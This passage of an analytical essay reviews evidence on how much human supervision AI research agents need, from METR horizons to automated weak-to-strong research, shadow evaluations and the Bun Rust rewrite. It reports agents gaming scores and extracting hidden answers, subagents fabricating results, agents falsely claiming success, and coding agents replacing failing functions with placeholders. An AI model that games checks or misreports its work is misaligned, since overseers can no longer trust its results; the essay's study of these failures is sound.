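Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, h₀ is wrong but d is unaffected. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

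The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings between Opus 3 and Opus 4.6 fall below 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so the early part of the trend probably overstates progress. The later doublings don't have this problem, but their confidence intervals are wide.

### The same agents on a laboratory's own tasks

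METR describes its human times as those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. Someone who already works on the code would usually be faster, so a 12-hour task in METR's suite may take them much less than 12 hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

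Figures from OpenAI suggest that this makes a large practical difference. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined its agents' performance on internal work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Taken at face value, this puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's own research at roughly three hours, compared with the working week reported for METR's tasks. Performance varied considerably by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

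Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Part of this difference may come from the extrapolation, because Naam inferred the METR horizons from a general index of model capability. But the simpler comparison above still shows a more than tenfold gap. A laboratory that used METR's horizon to decide how long to leave an agent alone would probably leave it alone for too long.

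### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

The tasks used to measure these horizons have known solutions, but a program can also score attempts at an unsolved problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents one such problem, which was to find better ways of training a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

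In the main version, the models had to decide which of two chat answers was better. A small model with about half a billion parameters acted as the teacher and labeled examples, often wrongly. A student model about eight times as large then learned from those labels. A student that simply copies its teacher will copy the mistakes too, so the agents had to find a method that drew on what the student already knew. The score was the performance gap recovered:

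PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

In this formula, w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c is the accuracy the student would reach with correct labels, and s is the accuracy the student reaches with the method being tested. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached 0.23. The team then started nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, where it could propose an idea, write the code, train a model and submit predictions to a separate scoring service that held the correct answers. Agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download each other's code. Within five days, the agents reached 0.97. They had worked a combined 800 hours, which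 cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour.

One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It compares each label with the student's initial prediction to calculate how probable each answer is. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method then repeats the calculation with the improved student. The researchers found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and understanding and verifying them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

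The comparison with people was uneven. The two researchers tuned published methods for a week, whereas the agents could invent their own and had 800 hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data effectively became tuning data. The score of 0.97 is therefore probably too optimistic. The team tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding problems to see whether they worked elsewhere. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding.

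The probability method described above was less successful at production scale. Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, and it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The larger model's initial preferences among the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped. They tried only one way, so the result is weak evidence against the method, but a very high score on small models was a poor guide to its value in production.

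The agents also gamed the score. They found patterns in the mathematics data that pointed to the right answer without the teacher's help, and they ran the coding solutions to see which ones worked. Some retrained the same model with different random settings and kept the run that happened to score best, and some used the scoring service to work out a few of the hidden answers. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, which is too strict to be practical.

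### What people still supplied

People did much of the work in this experiment besides setting the agents' direction, which Anthropic's essay calls "the only meaningful role a human played." That description is true of the period when the agents were running, but people also chose the problem, defined the score, and picked models small enough to train in under two hours. They assembled three datasets and tried to remove anything from them that would give away the answers. They tuned the earlier methods that the agents started from and built the sandboxes, forum and scoring service. During and after the runs, they looked for cheating and tested the best ideas on new data.

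Wen and colleagues compared nine agents that had no research direction with nine that each had a different, loosely described one. The group with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

In development runs, more detailed instructions made agents do worse, whether the instructions were a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing or, much more harmfully, a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written beforehand. Many of those ideas sounded reasonable but failed in practice, and an agent committed to one of them could not react to early results.

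Wen and colleagues found that human directions helped the agents, while Chen and colleagues later found that ideas from experienced researchers made no difference. The two experiments used different models and problems, but the form of the help may better explain the results. Wen and colleagues' directions were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing. Chen and colleagues' scaffold may already have given the agents enough variety without human help. If variety is what matters, a program could assign the directions, and this part of the human contribution would be fairly easy to automate.

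### When an automatic score is not enough

An agent can fail at a task even when its work is scored automatically. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers that had won recognition at major AI conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. They kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison. An agent had to come up with its own method that beat the older ones. The topics ranged from reinforcement learning to splitting materials-science text into units that a model can process.

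An agent using GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times and beat the older methods in only one of the 15 runs. The tasks contained 39 sub-tasks, such as testing a method on another dataset, and on average the agent produced valid results for 26.5% of them. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. It managed time and computing resources badly, trusted weak hypotheses too much, and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 had similar problems.

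However, the one successful run beat the solution in the original paper, a highly rated study of how to explain a model's predictions about data that changes over time. Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that agents can sometimes match the best human work but can't do so reliably.

Several differences help explain why Wen and colleagues' agents did so much better. They used a newer model, worked in a team and had about 90 hours each, while a ResearchGym agent worked alone for 12 to 24 hours with $10 to $20 to spend on model use. Wen and colleagues' 0.97 is also the best result from a large number of attempts, whereas ResearchGym's one in 15 is a success rate.

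An unreliable agent can still produce an excellent best result if it has enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 in 15 chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 87%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not fully independent and four of the ResearchGym tasks had no successes at all. An automatic score greatly reduces the need for people because a program can then pick out a good result without anyone reading the failures. Without a score, somebody has to judge all 30 attempts, which can take people far more effort than it takes to have agents run them.

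### Who chooses the problem and the measure

In all of these experiments, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success before the agents began. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 conference papers and filtered out theoretical work, papers without public code or data, and projects that needed too much computing power. They then selected five of the remaining 90 by hand. The results therefore apply to research that fits this format, and they can't show how well an agent would find a question worth a paper. Computer-checked mathematics has the same limitation, because checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

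A score also cannot show whether it measures the right thing. The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment did what the score rewarded, and only the separate trial on a production model showed that one of the best methods achieved little there. Similarly, faster progress on well-specified tasks need not speed up a whole laboratory by the same amount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question.

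Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need research judgment. If good judgment only means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different directions might work just as well. This is plausible for their experiment, where agents could easily make many attempts and the score identified the best one. It is less convincing for choosing the problem, because there was no score for whether weak-to-strong supervision was the right problem to spend 800 hours on. Anthropic also reports that Claude still lags well behind people at choosing goals.

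## Open-ended research done by agents and judged by experts

When no program can score a piece of research, someone who knows the subject has to read it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of a paper that was finished but not yet public, then asked the paper's own authors to grade the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it. The agent cannot look up the findings or remember them from its training. The graders are unusually well qualified, since they have already spent months on the same question.

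### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In one, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues wrote the other, on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when a change in the incoming data makes the predictions less accurate but stays silent when the change is harmless.

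The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from several companies. Each had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional credits for graphics chips, and web access. An agent could hand work to subagents, which are separate instances of the model. One subagent acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

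The authors worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and the team intervened only three times. It fixed a bug in the scaffold, asked for a more readable rewrite, and extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject". None of these interventions gave the agents any information about the research itself.

The authors rejected both papers.

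| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

This did not greatly surprise the team's collaborators. Twelve of them had made predictions beforehand, and their median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%. But they were much too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments, sent off drafts for review by web and email, and typeset complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. The only technical obstacle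 that needed a person was the bug in OpenClaw.

Both graders were also impressed by the agents' literature reviews and said that the initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought it was significant that a model trained to imitate the style of misaligned answers did not go on to give misaligned advice. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the warning signals the TabPFN agent had tested don't work, but objected when the agent went on to conclude that no signal from inside the model could work.

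### Five failures and what a supervisor would have had to do

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to an essay that two of its members wrote for AI as Normal Technology. It identified five recurring failures.

The agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable paper needs. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The clearest example is the TabPFN agent, which inferred a general impossibility from a few failed signals. A supervisor would have had to set a standard of evidence early on, such as requiring a large enough test on real data before the agent could abandon a hypothesis, and then reject the general claim. To do this, the supervisor would need to know what evidence convinces researchers in the field.

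The agents also responded to criticism without rethinking the work. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. In the personality project, both the AI reviewer and Africa objected that the agent had hand-picked its traits. But the AI reviewer listed this alongside many minor points, and the agents mostly responded to such reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A supervisor would have had to pick out the objection that mattered and propose a new design, such as Africa's suggestion to take the traits from an established psychological scheme or an earlier paper.

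Neither agent started over when its approach was failing. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but the first gave some positive results, and the agent stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and, with more than 100 hours left, committed to a paper about why the alarm could not be built. A supervisor reading the log on the second morning would have had to stop that paper and send the agent back to try other approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have contributed, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure.

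Both agents managed their resources badly. The personality agent used just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although they could check their spending at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again. A supervisor would have had to hold the agent to a schedule and refuse to let it finish early.

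Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Each had one credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS, which allows nine, would have rejected them without review. To prevent this, someone would have had to keep a list of the rules, repeat them during the run and check the drafts against them.

A program can do the last two jobs, since they only involve counting pages, hours and dollars. The first three require someone who knows the field, though they may not take that person long. Most of the advice would have fitted into a few messages, like the five-minute conversation that rescued Prolific's training experiment. Nobody has tested whether such messages would have saved either paper.

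None of these failures involved deception, and the team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better. Subagents did make up or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught every case. When a repeat of the TabPFN experiment seemed to overturn its negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. One agent put an access token in its code repository, which is a security risk. A supervisor who checked only whether the agents had reported their experiments honestly would probably have passed both papers, so someone would still have needed to judge the research itself.

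### How much two papers can show

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. Most of them recurred. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. By the time it began to scale up a solution, it had spent most of its credits, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing the paper. It improved on the first agent in one respect, by finding and using a dataset in which the data had changed naturally.

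*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a much larger set of runs, 800 on 100 tasks in seven fields. It sorts the failures into 45 patterns and attributes the failures of reasoning to one underlying limitation: agents don't reliably compare their conclusions with their results, act on a mismatch and question the approach. An AI system sorted the failures, and human experts checked its work on 50 runs, so this evidence is broader but less deep than that from the shadow evaluations.

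The graders were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa commented that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper," though he said he would leave this out of a real review. A grader who thinks this may well mark down a different approach. Still, bias is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. The main complaints concern particular datasets, measures and claims that other people can check, and the AI reviewers raised many of them too. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it might be, because the agents' reviewer rejected every draft and nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

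The small sample is a more serious problem, because two papers cannot represent AI research as a whole. Much of a laboratory's progress may also come from work that would never impress a conference reviewer. The study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they discuss how this could have affected their choices. To counter any bias, they recruited collaborators with different views and released the reviews, along with logs for the project whose paper is now public.

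Claude Opus 4.8 was not the strongest model available even in August 2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities on frontier AI research. They plan further shadow evaluations with Fable 5 and Opus 5, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Papers that passed peer review

An earlier experiment appears to contradict these rejections. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another major machine-learning conference (*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, 2026). The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average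 acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew it, as arranged in advance.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. If three papers of ordinary quality each had an independent 70% chance, about two would get in on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

By that standard, one success in three is below average. People had also picked the most promising output at each stage, though they did not edit the text. The team's own researchers reviewed the three papers and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

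Peer review is also an unreliable measure at more selective venues. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers have a few hours and are not expected to check every line. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances, so an acceptance means little unless the developer also reports the rejections.

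Automated review makes it possible to grade many more papers. Yamada and colleagues found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers by newer models, with a strong correlation between score and model release date. The reviewer predicted conference decisions about as accurately as a second human committee, but it was much more lenient. Among papers from after its training period, it accepted 52% of those the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect papers that look more convincing rather than better research.

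*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 survey, gives two further reasons for caution. It cites a study in which only 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review, and human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims even in accepted work. It also describes experiments in which reviewers considered a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared and the projects based on human ideas scored higher.

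### Four attempts, with the failures reported

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe all four of their attempts to take an idea to a finished paper using models from 2025, including the three that failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the text.

Two of the failures concerned world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an action. In one, training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. The coding agent treated the delay as an error and replaced the proposed method with a simpler standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. In the other, the agent responded to a mistake in reproducing an existing system by simplifying repeatedly instead of fixing the mistake. The third failure, a project on getting several agents to coordinate,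 never got past the coding stage.

The fourth attempt showed that a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks does not work. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required the first author to be an AI system. The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave it a 4, roughly a borderline accept. The third AI reviewer gave it a 6, a strong accept, and identified no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer said the paper's scope was limited and that it mostly tested against simple alternatives.

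People chose the four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired them, and ended most of the failed experiments. They also edited the manuscript with Claude Code in two rounds, the second of which toned down overoptimistic claims. On the conference's disclosure form, Trehan and Chopra nevertheless rated the writing as at least 95% AI-generated. That figure may be accurate as a share of the text, but it is a poor measure of how much the paper needed people, because removing an unsupported claim changes only a few words.

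The older agents were too quick to announce success. One reported that its system matched the baseline, although the experiment contained only a dummy reward signal. The Opus 4.8 agents in the shadow evaluations tended to hedge so heavily that their graders struggled to tell what they had found. A supervisor would have had to catch the older agents' false claims and push the Opus 4.8 agents for a better question. The difference may come from the models, but the scaffolds and instructions also differed. False claims of success remain common elsewhere. In one study that *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* covers, 641 of 849 failed runs in Claude Code, across ten models, ended with a message that the work was complete.

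### Agents rediscovering published findings

A better scaffold can partly make up for agents' lack of persistence. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for each other to read. The agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and no humans intervened during the runs.

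Du and Chung gave agents the main questions of three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, which is reserved for the strongest submissions. They withheld the papers' findings and disabled web access. To grade the agents' final reports, they divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 discoveries, and GPT-5.5 judged how many of these the reports contained with supporting evidence. Its judgments largely agreed with those of an expert who graded blind.

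| Question | Station | Codex with several agents | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do game-playing agents form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station has two mechanisms meant to stop agents from giving up on ambitious ideas too soon, the failure that ruined the shadow evaluations. An AI supervisor makes each agent commit to a research proposal for a fixed period and allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases. The agents also have to stop at regular intervals and consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. When Du and Chung removed both mechanisms, recovery on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. A program can therefore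 do at least some of the supervision that a person would otherwise have to do.

The grading counts the discoveries that the agents recovered and doesn't penalise weak or irrelevant material around them, as a conference reviewer would, so these scores don't mean that the agents did 63% of the work of a good paper. Du and Chung also supplied the experimental setup, including trained models for the first two questions. The third question required the agents to train their own networks, and recovery was much lower. Instead of explaining how the networks remember, the agents often worked on improving the networks' memory, which gave them a number to optimise. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

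The original papers were also public, so the models might have seen them in training. That can't explain Station's advantage, because the competing systems used some of the same models. Chung co-authored one of the three papers, which could have influenced how the two researchers set up that task.

To judge the agents' choice of questions, Du and Chung asked an author of the paper on internal plans to rate 24 proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author scored 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5 and said that they focused too much on minor details. The graders in the shadow evaluations reached a similar judgment, although the scaffold kept agents on course far more successfully.

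In one project without a reference paper, Station's agents studied subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that the trait transferred best when training used a moderate number of added parameters, a result that human researchers had reached independently. They also found a way to restore the transfer when it failed, which Du and Chung believe nobody had reported before. But people had to screen the agents' output for interesting findings and validate the promising ones.

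### From one model to the next

The clearest comparison between model generations comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Unnamed outside testers gave the model a machine-learning task whose unpublished solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated, based on human attempts at a simplified version, that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with those four insights, implement them and test them.

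The researchers who developed the task considered this a significant step up. But Mythos Preview missed the last insight and did not finish the task, partly because it had little time and partly because of familiar weaknesses. It judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The task also had a clear signal of success and fairly fast feedback, which makes it easier than the questions in the shadow evaluations. The two additional insights are encouraging evidence of progress, but one task isn't enough to estimate the rate of progress.

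METR found similarly mixed results when it tested Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported in June. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic later similarly described Claude Fable 5.1 as still well below its human researchers and engineers.

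For the newest models, much of the published evidence on open-ended work comes from AI graders. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI models reviewed the papers and rated them high for correctness but low for novelty, clarity and general relevance. They judged most of the papers to be at or near workshop level, and none to be clearly good enough for a main conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they wrote that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

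*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and other models on complete physics projects, using programs to check the results and GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the research. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the first round, it made the same pass-or-fail decision as GPT-5.6 Sol on almost all of GPT-6 Astra's work, but it was more lenient towards models from its own family. A laboratory using such grades to decide how much supervision its own model needs would have to allow for that bias or bring in human experts.

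## Projects that recorded what the humans did

Finished papers rarely show how often someone had to rescue the project, but a few teams have published that information. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent work on a single problem for about ten weeks and published a table of their interventions in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*.

The agent had to improve a vision transformer, a type of neural network, that classifies images. Most vision transformers compare different parts of an image with each other, but this one compares channels, the features that the network computes across the whole image. Much less research exists on this design, so the agent could not copy a standard recipe. It proposed one change at a time, trained the network, and kept the change only if accuracy rose. It ran about 100 experiments, first on two sets of small images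 (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and then on the much larger ImageNet.

### Nine interventions

The table lists all nine interventions and sorts them by purpose. Some had more than one.

| When | What the researchers did | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start of phase 1 | Issued a brief with the question, constraints, computing budget and procedure | Goal-setting |
| During phase 1 | Told the agent to end its turn after submitting a job instead of repeatedly checking the queue | Discipline |
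| Before phase 1b | Gave the agent access to the literature, allowed changes to the code, and made it cite a source for each idea or label the idea as its own | Change of direction, discipline |
| Before phase 2 | Allowed a larger network, switched to a harder dataset, and told the agent to re-tune its training settings | Goal-setting, change of direction |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural ideas instead of new settings | Change of direction |
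| During phase 2 | Made the agent read its full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document | Discipline |
| Before phase 3 | Required bold structural ideas and a novelty check for each, and offered a menu of five example directions | Change of direction, discipline |
| Start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet and set a testing procedure | Goal-setting |
| End of phase 3 | Stopped the project | Goal-setting |

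Safdar and Saadeldin call all nine strategic and say that the agent made every tactical decision, such as which idea to test next. The agent did choose the individual experiments, but the changes of direction had a large effect on the kind of experiment it ran. In phase 1, 2 of its 42 experiments changed the code, and the rest changed settings. In phase 1b, 16 of 21 changed the code. The share of successful experiments rose from 21% in the long final stretch of phase 1 to 38% in phase 1b. The researchers had changed several things at once, so they could not tell how much of this came from the literature and how much from the new instructions.

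A short instruction could also have a large effect. The agent had carried its training settings over from the small dataset to the harder one, and it reconsidered them only after the researchers told it to. Two of the resulting reversals added 1.07 percentage points of accuracy, about half of the 2.03 points gained in phase 2.

The agent sometimes recognised that it was stuck. Late in phase 3, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different design, then proposed another small variation on the current one. Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame their own procedure, which required the agent to keep or discard each change immediately, so it couldn't pursue an idea that made results worse before improving them. This explanation is plausible, but they did only one run and didn't test a different procedure.

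### Whether the menu shaped the findings

Before phase 3, the researchers gave the agent a list of five ways to redesign the network's attention mechanism, the part that compares channels: extra stages that compress the image, low-rank methods (which approximate a large table of numbers with smaller ones), sparse methods that keep only the strongest connections, a combination of local and global comparisons, and linear mechanisms that need less computation. They described these as examples and told the agent to develop new ideas from the literature.

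The agent tried versions of all five within its first seven recorded experiments of phase 3. The research brief had already mentioned sparse and linear methods, but the agent had not proposed either on its own. Both changes it kept in phase 3 were low-rank. The agent chose the specific method itself, adapting it from a published design called Linformer, and decided where in the network to put it.

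The menu therefore shaped what the agent tried and probably the final design. It is less clear whether the menu improved the result, because the two changes raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, which could be chance, and there is no run without the menu for comparison. The agent's habit of making small variations was already clear in the earlier phases, so the menu can't explain it. But because of the menu, phase 3 is poor evidence that the agent could find bold new directions by itself.

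People may have made their largest contribution before the agent started. The agent's first experiment added 21.4 of the 26.9 points it gained on CIFAR-10, and the log lists that experiment as a settings change only. The agent apparently switched on a component that was already in the code it received.

### What the list left out

The researchers also did work that isn't counted in the nine interventions. They wrote a script to block training on a shared login machine after the agent twice tried it, and another to simplify the queue reports after the agent mistook waiting jobs for running ones. They rewrote the main instructions whenever the agent's behaviour drifted. They once removed the template for its log to save tokens, and its decisions got worse.

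They also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and unblocking the agent while it was active. If it was active every day for ten weeks, that adds up to 70 to 140 hours. The table leaves out this daily work and shows only nine times when the project needed a person.

### Babysitting in the telecom study

Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, call this kind of upkeep "babysitting". They studied agents at Nokia Bell Labs that had to improve a search system for telecom faults. The system takes an engineer's report of a problem and searches hundreds of thousands of documents for one about the same incident or its solution. The agents could change how the system represented documents, its training data and its training method.

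The researchers ran eight campaigns with three models, all of which needed help to keep going. Agents went idle or stopped early despite instructions never to stop, and often left much of the graphics chips' memory unused. Cursor's Composer 2.5 often repeated experiments it had already run. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to debug scripts instead of running experiments. GPT-OSS, an open model, often explained how to start a team of agents instead of starting one, and succeeded only once in dozens of attempts.

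None of this required knowledge of telecom. The researchers fixed the stopping with a short script that reopened the agent's session whenever it ended and told it to continue. A program could take over part of the person's job, as with the reminder to take stock in Prolific's experiment, but somebody still had to monitor the campaigns and decide when to end them.

The agents' best system put a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0% for Nokia's best human-designed system. That is 90% of the human result, but on a measure that considers the first ten documents, the agents reached only about 80%. The project took 10 weeks, while the human-designed system had taken about 10 months. Min and colleagues warn that the times aren't directly comparable, because the agents started with people's data, code, tests and earlier results. They describe the kind of babysitting the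 agents needed, but don't report how many times they intervened or how long it took them.

In some campaigns, the researchers told the agents about three techniques used in the best human-designed system, but no agent tried any of them. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also ignored suggestions in its brief until the researchers required bold ideas and made it justify the novelty of each. Good advice in the instructions may therefore achieve little unless a person or a rule makes the agent act on it.

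### A budget of ten steers

In the MIT memo *pAI/MSc*, Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026) describe a system of 23 specialised agents that turns a researcher's hypothesis into a draft paper on machine-learning theory. They want it to need at most ten "steers" per paper, compared with the thousand or so prompts they say such a paper often takes with ordinary AI tools. A steer is a deliberate human intervention that changes the direction, constraints or scope of a run, and the initial task description counts as a way to steer.

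The memo reports no measured number of steers, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave that evaluation to future work. Ten is therefore a goal, and it is unclear whether the system has met it.

Counting steers can also understate how much work people did. By this definition, Safdar and Saadeldin's project would probably fit within the budget, since its table has only nine entries. The hours of monitoring would not count unless they led to a change of course. A detailed research brief and a one-line nudge could each count as one steer. Limiting steers might also encourage people to write longer instructions at the start, which would reduce the count without necessarily reducing the work.

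### One engineer and 64 agents

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, took a lot of supervision but little human coding. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

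Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on 3 files, Claude started on all 1,448, with up to 64 instances working at once. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. The agents began by overwriting each other's work, so Sumner had Claude forbid the commands that caused this. Later, when asked to make the code compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both problems stopped within hours. One such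 intervention could correct dozens of agents, so the number of interventions would be a poor measure of Sumner's influence.

Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked with either version of the program, so the translation could be scored largely automatically. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were actually running.

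Users and developers later found 19 new faults that the tests had missed, and the team has fixed them all. In one case, a necessary instruction was inside an internal check that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the feature worked during development and failed after release. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review after the merge. People review the fixes that agents propose for newly discovered bugs.

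Sumner estimates that translating the code by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or roughly 700 working days in total. With the model, it took 11 days of one engineer's time and about $165,000 in model use. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the model saved a great deal of human work. The engineer still had to know Bun well enough to plan the translation and recognise a bad workaround.

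### A few prompts and a month of checking

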